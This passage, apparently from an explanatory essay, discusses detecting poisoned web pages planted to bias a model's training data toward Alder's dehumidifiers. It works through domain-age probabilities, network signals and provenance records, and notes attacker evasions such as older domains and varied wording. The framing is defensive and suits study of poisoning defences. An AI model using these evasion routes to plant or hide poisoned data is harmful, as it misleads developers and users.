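A site's history is still useful when it supports other evidence. In the dehumidifier example, 250 planted pages and 4,000 honest ones favored Alder's machines, so a page picked at random from these had a 5.9% chance of being planted. Suppose that 60% of the planted pages were on domains less than a year old, compared with 5% of the honest ones. A reviewer who looked only at the new domains would find 150 planted pages and 200 honest ones, so the chance that a given page was planted would rise to 43%.

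Shared owners, identical page designs or links between supposedly independent sites could raise suspicion. A person could then investigate a few hundred sites as a group, much as platforms investigate networks of fake accounts.

An attacker who knew about these checks could use older domains, since a domain's age doesn't show who controls it now. Text planted on other people's websites would also look as trustworthy as the sites themselves. Reviewers would have to repeat their checks, because a site they approved last year may have a new owner.

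Provenance records would help most after someone found the first poisoned page. If the developer had kept every document's address and collection date, software could pull out everything else from the same site, or from other sites with the same owner, for a person to check. Without those records, the developer could search only for similar wording, which a careful attacker would have varied.
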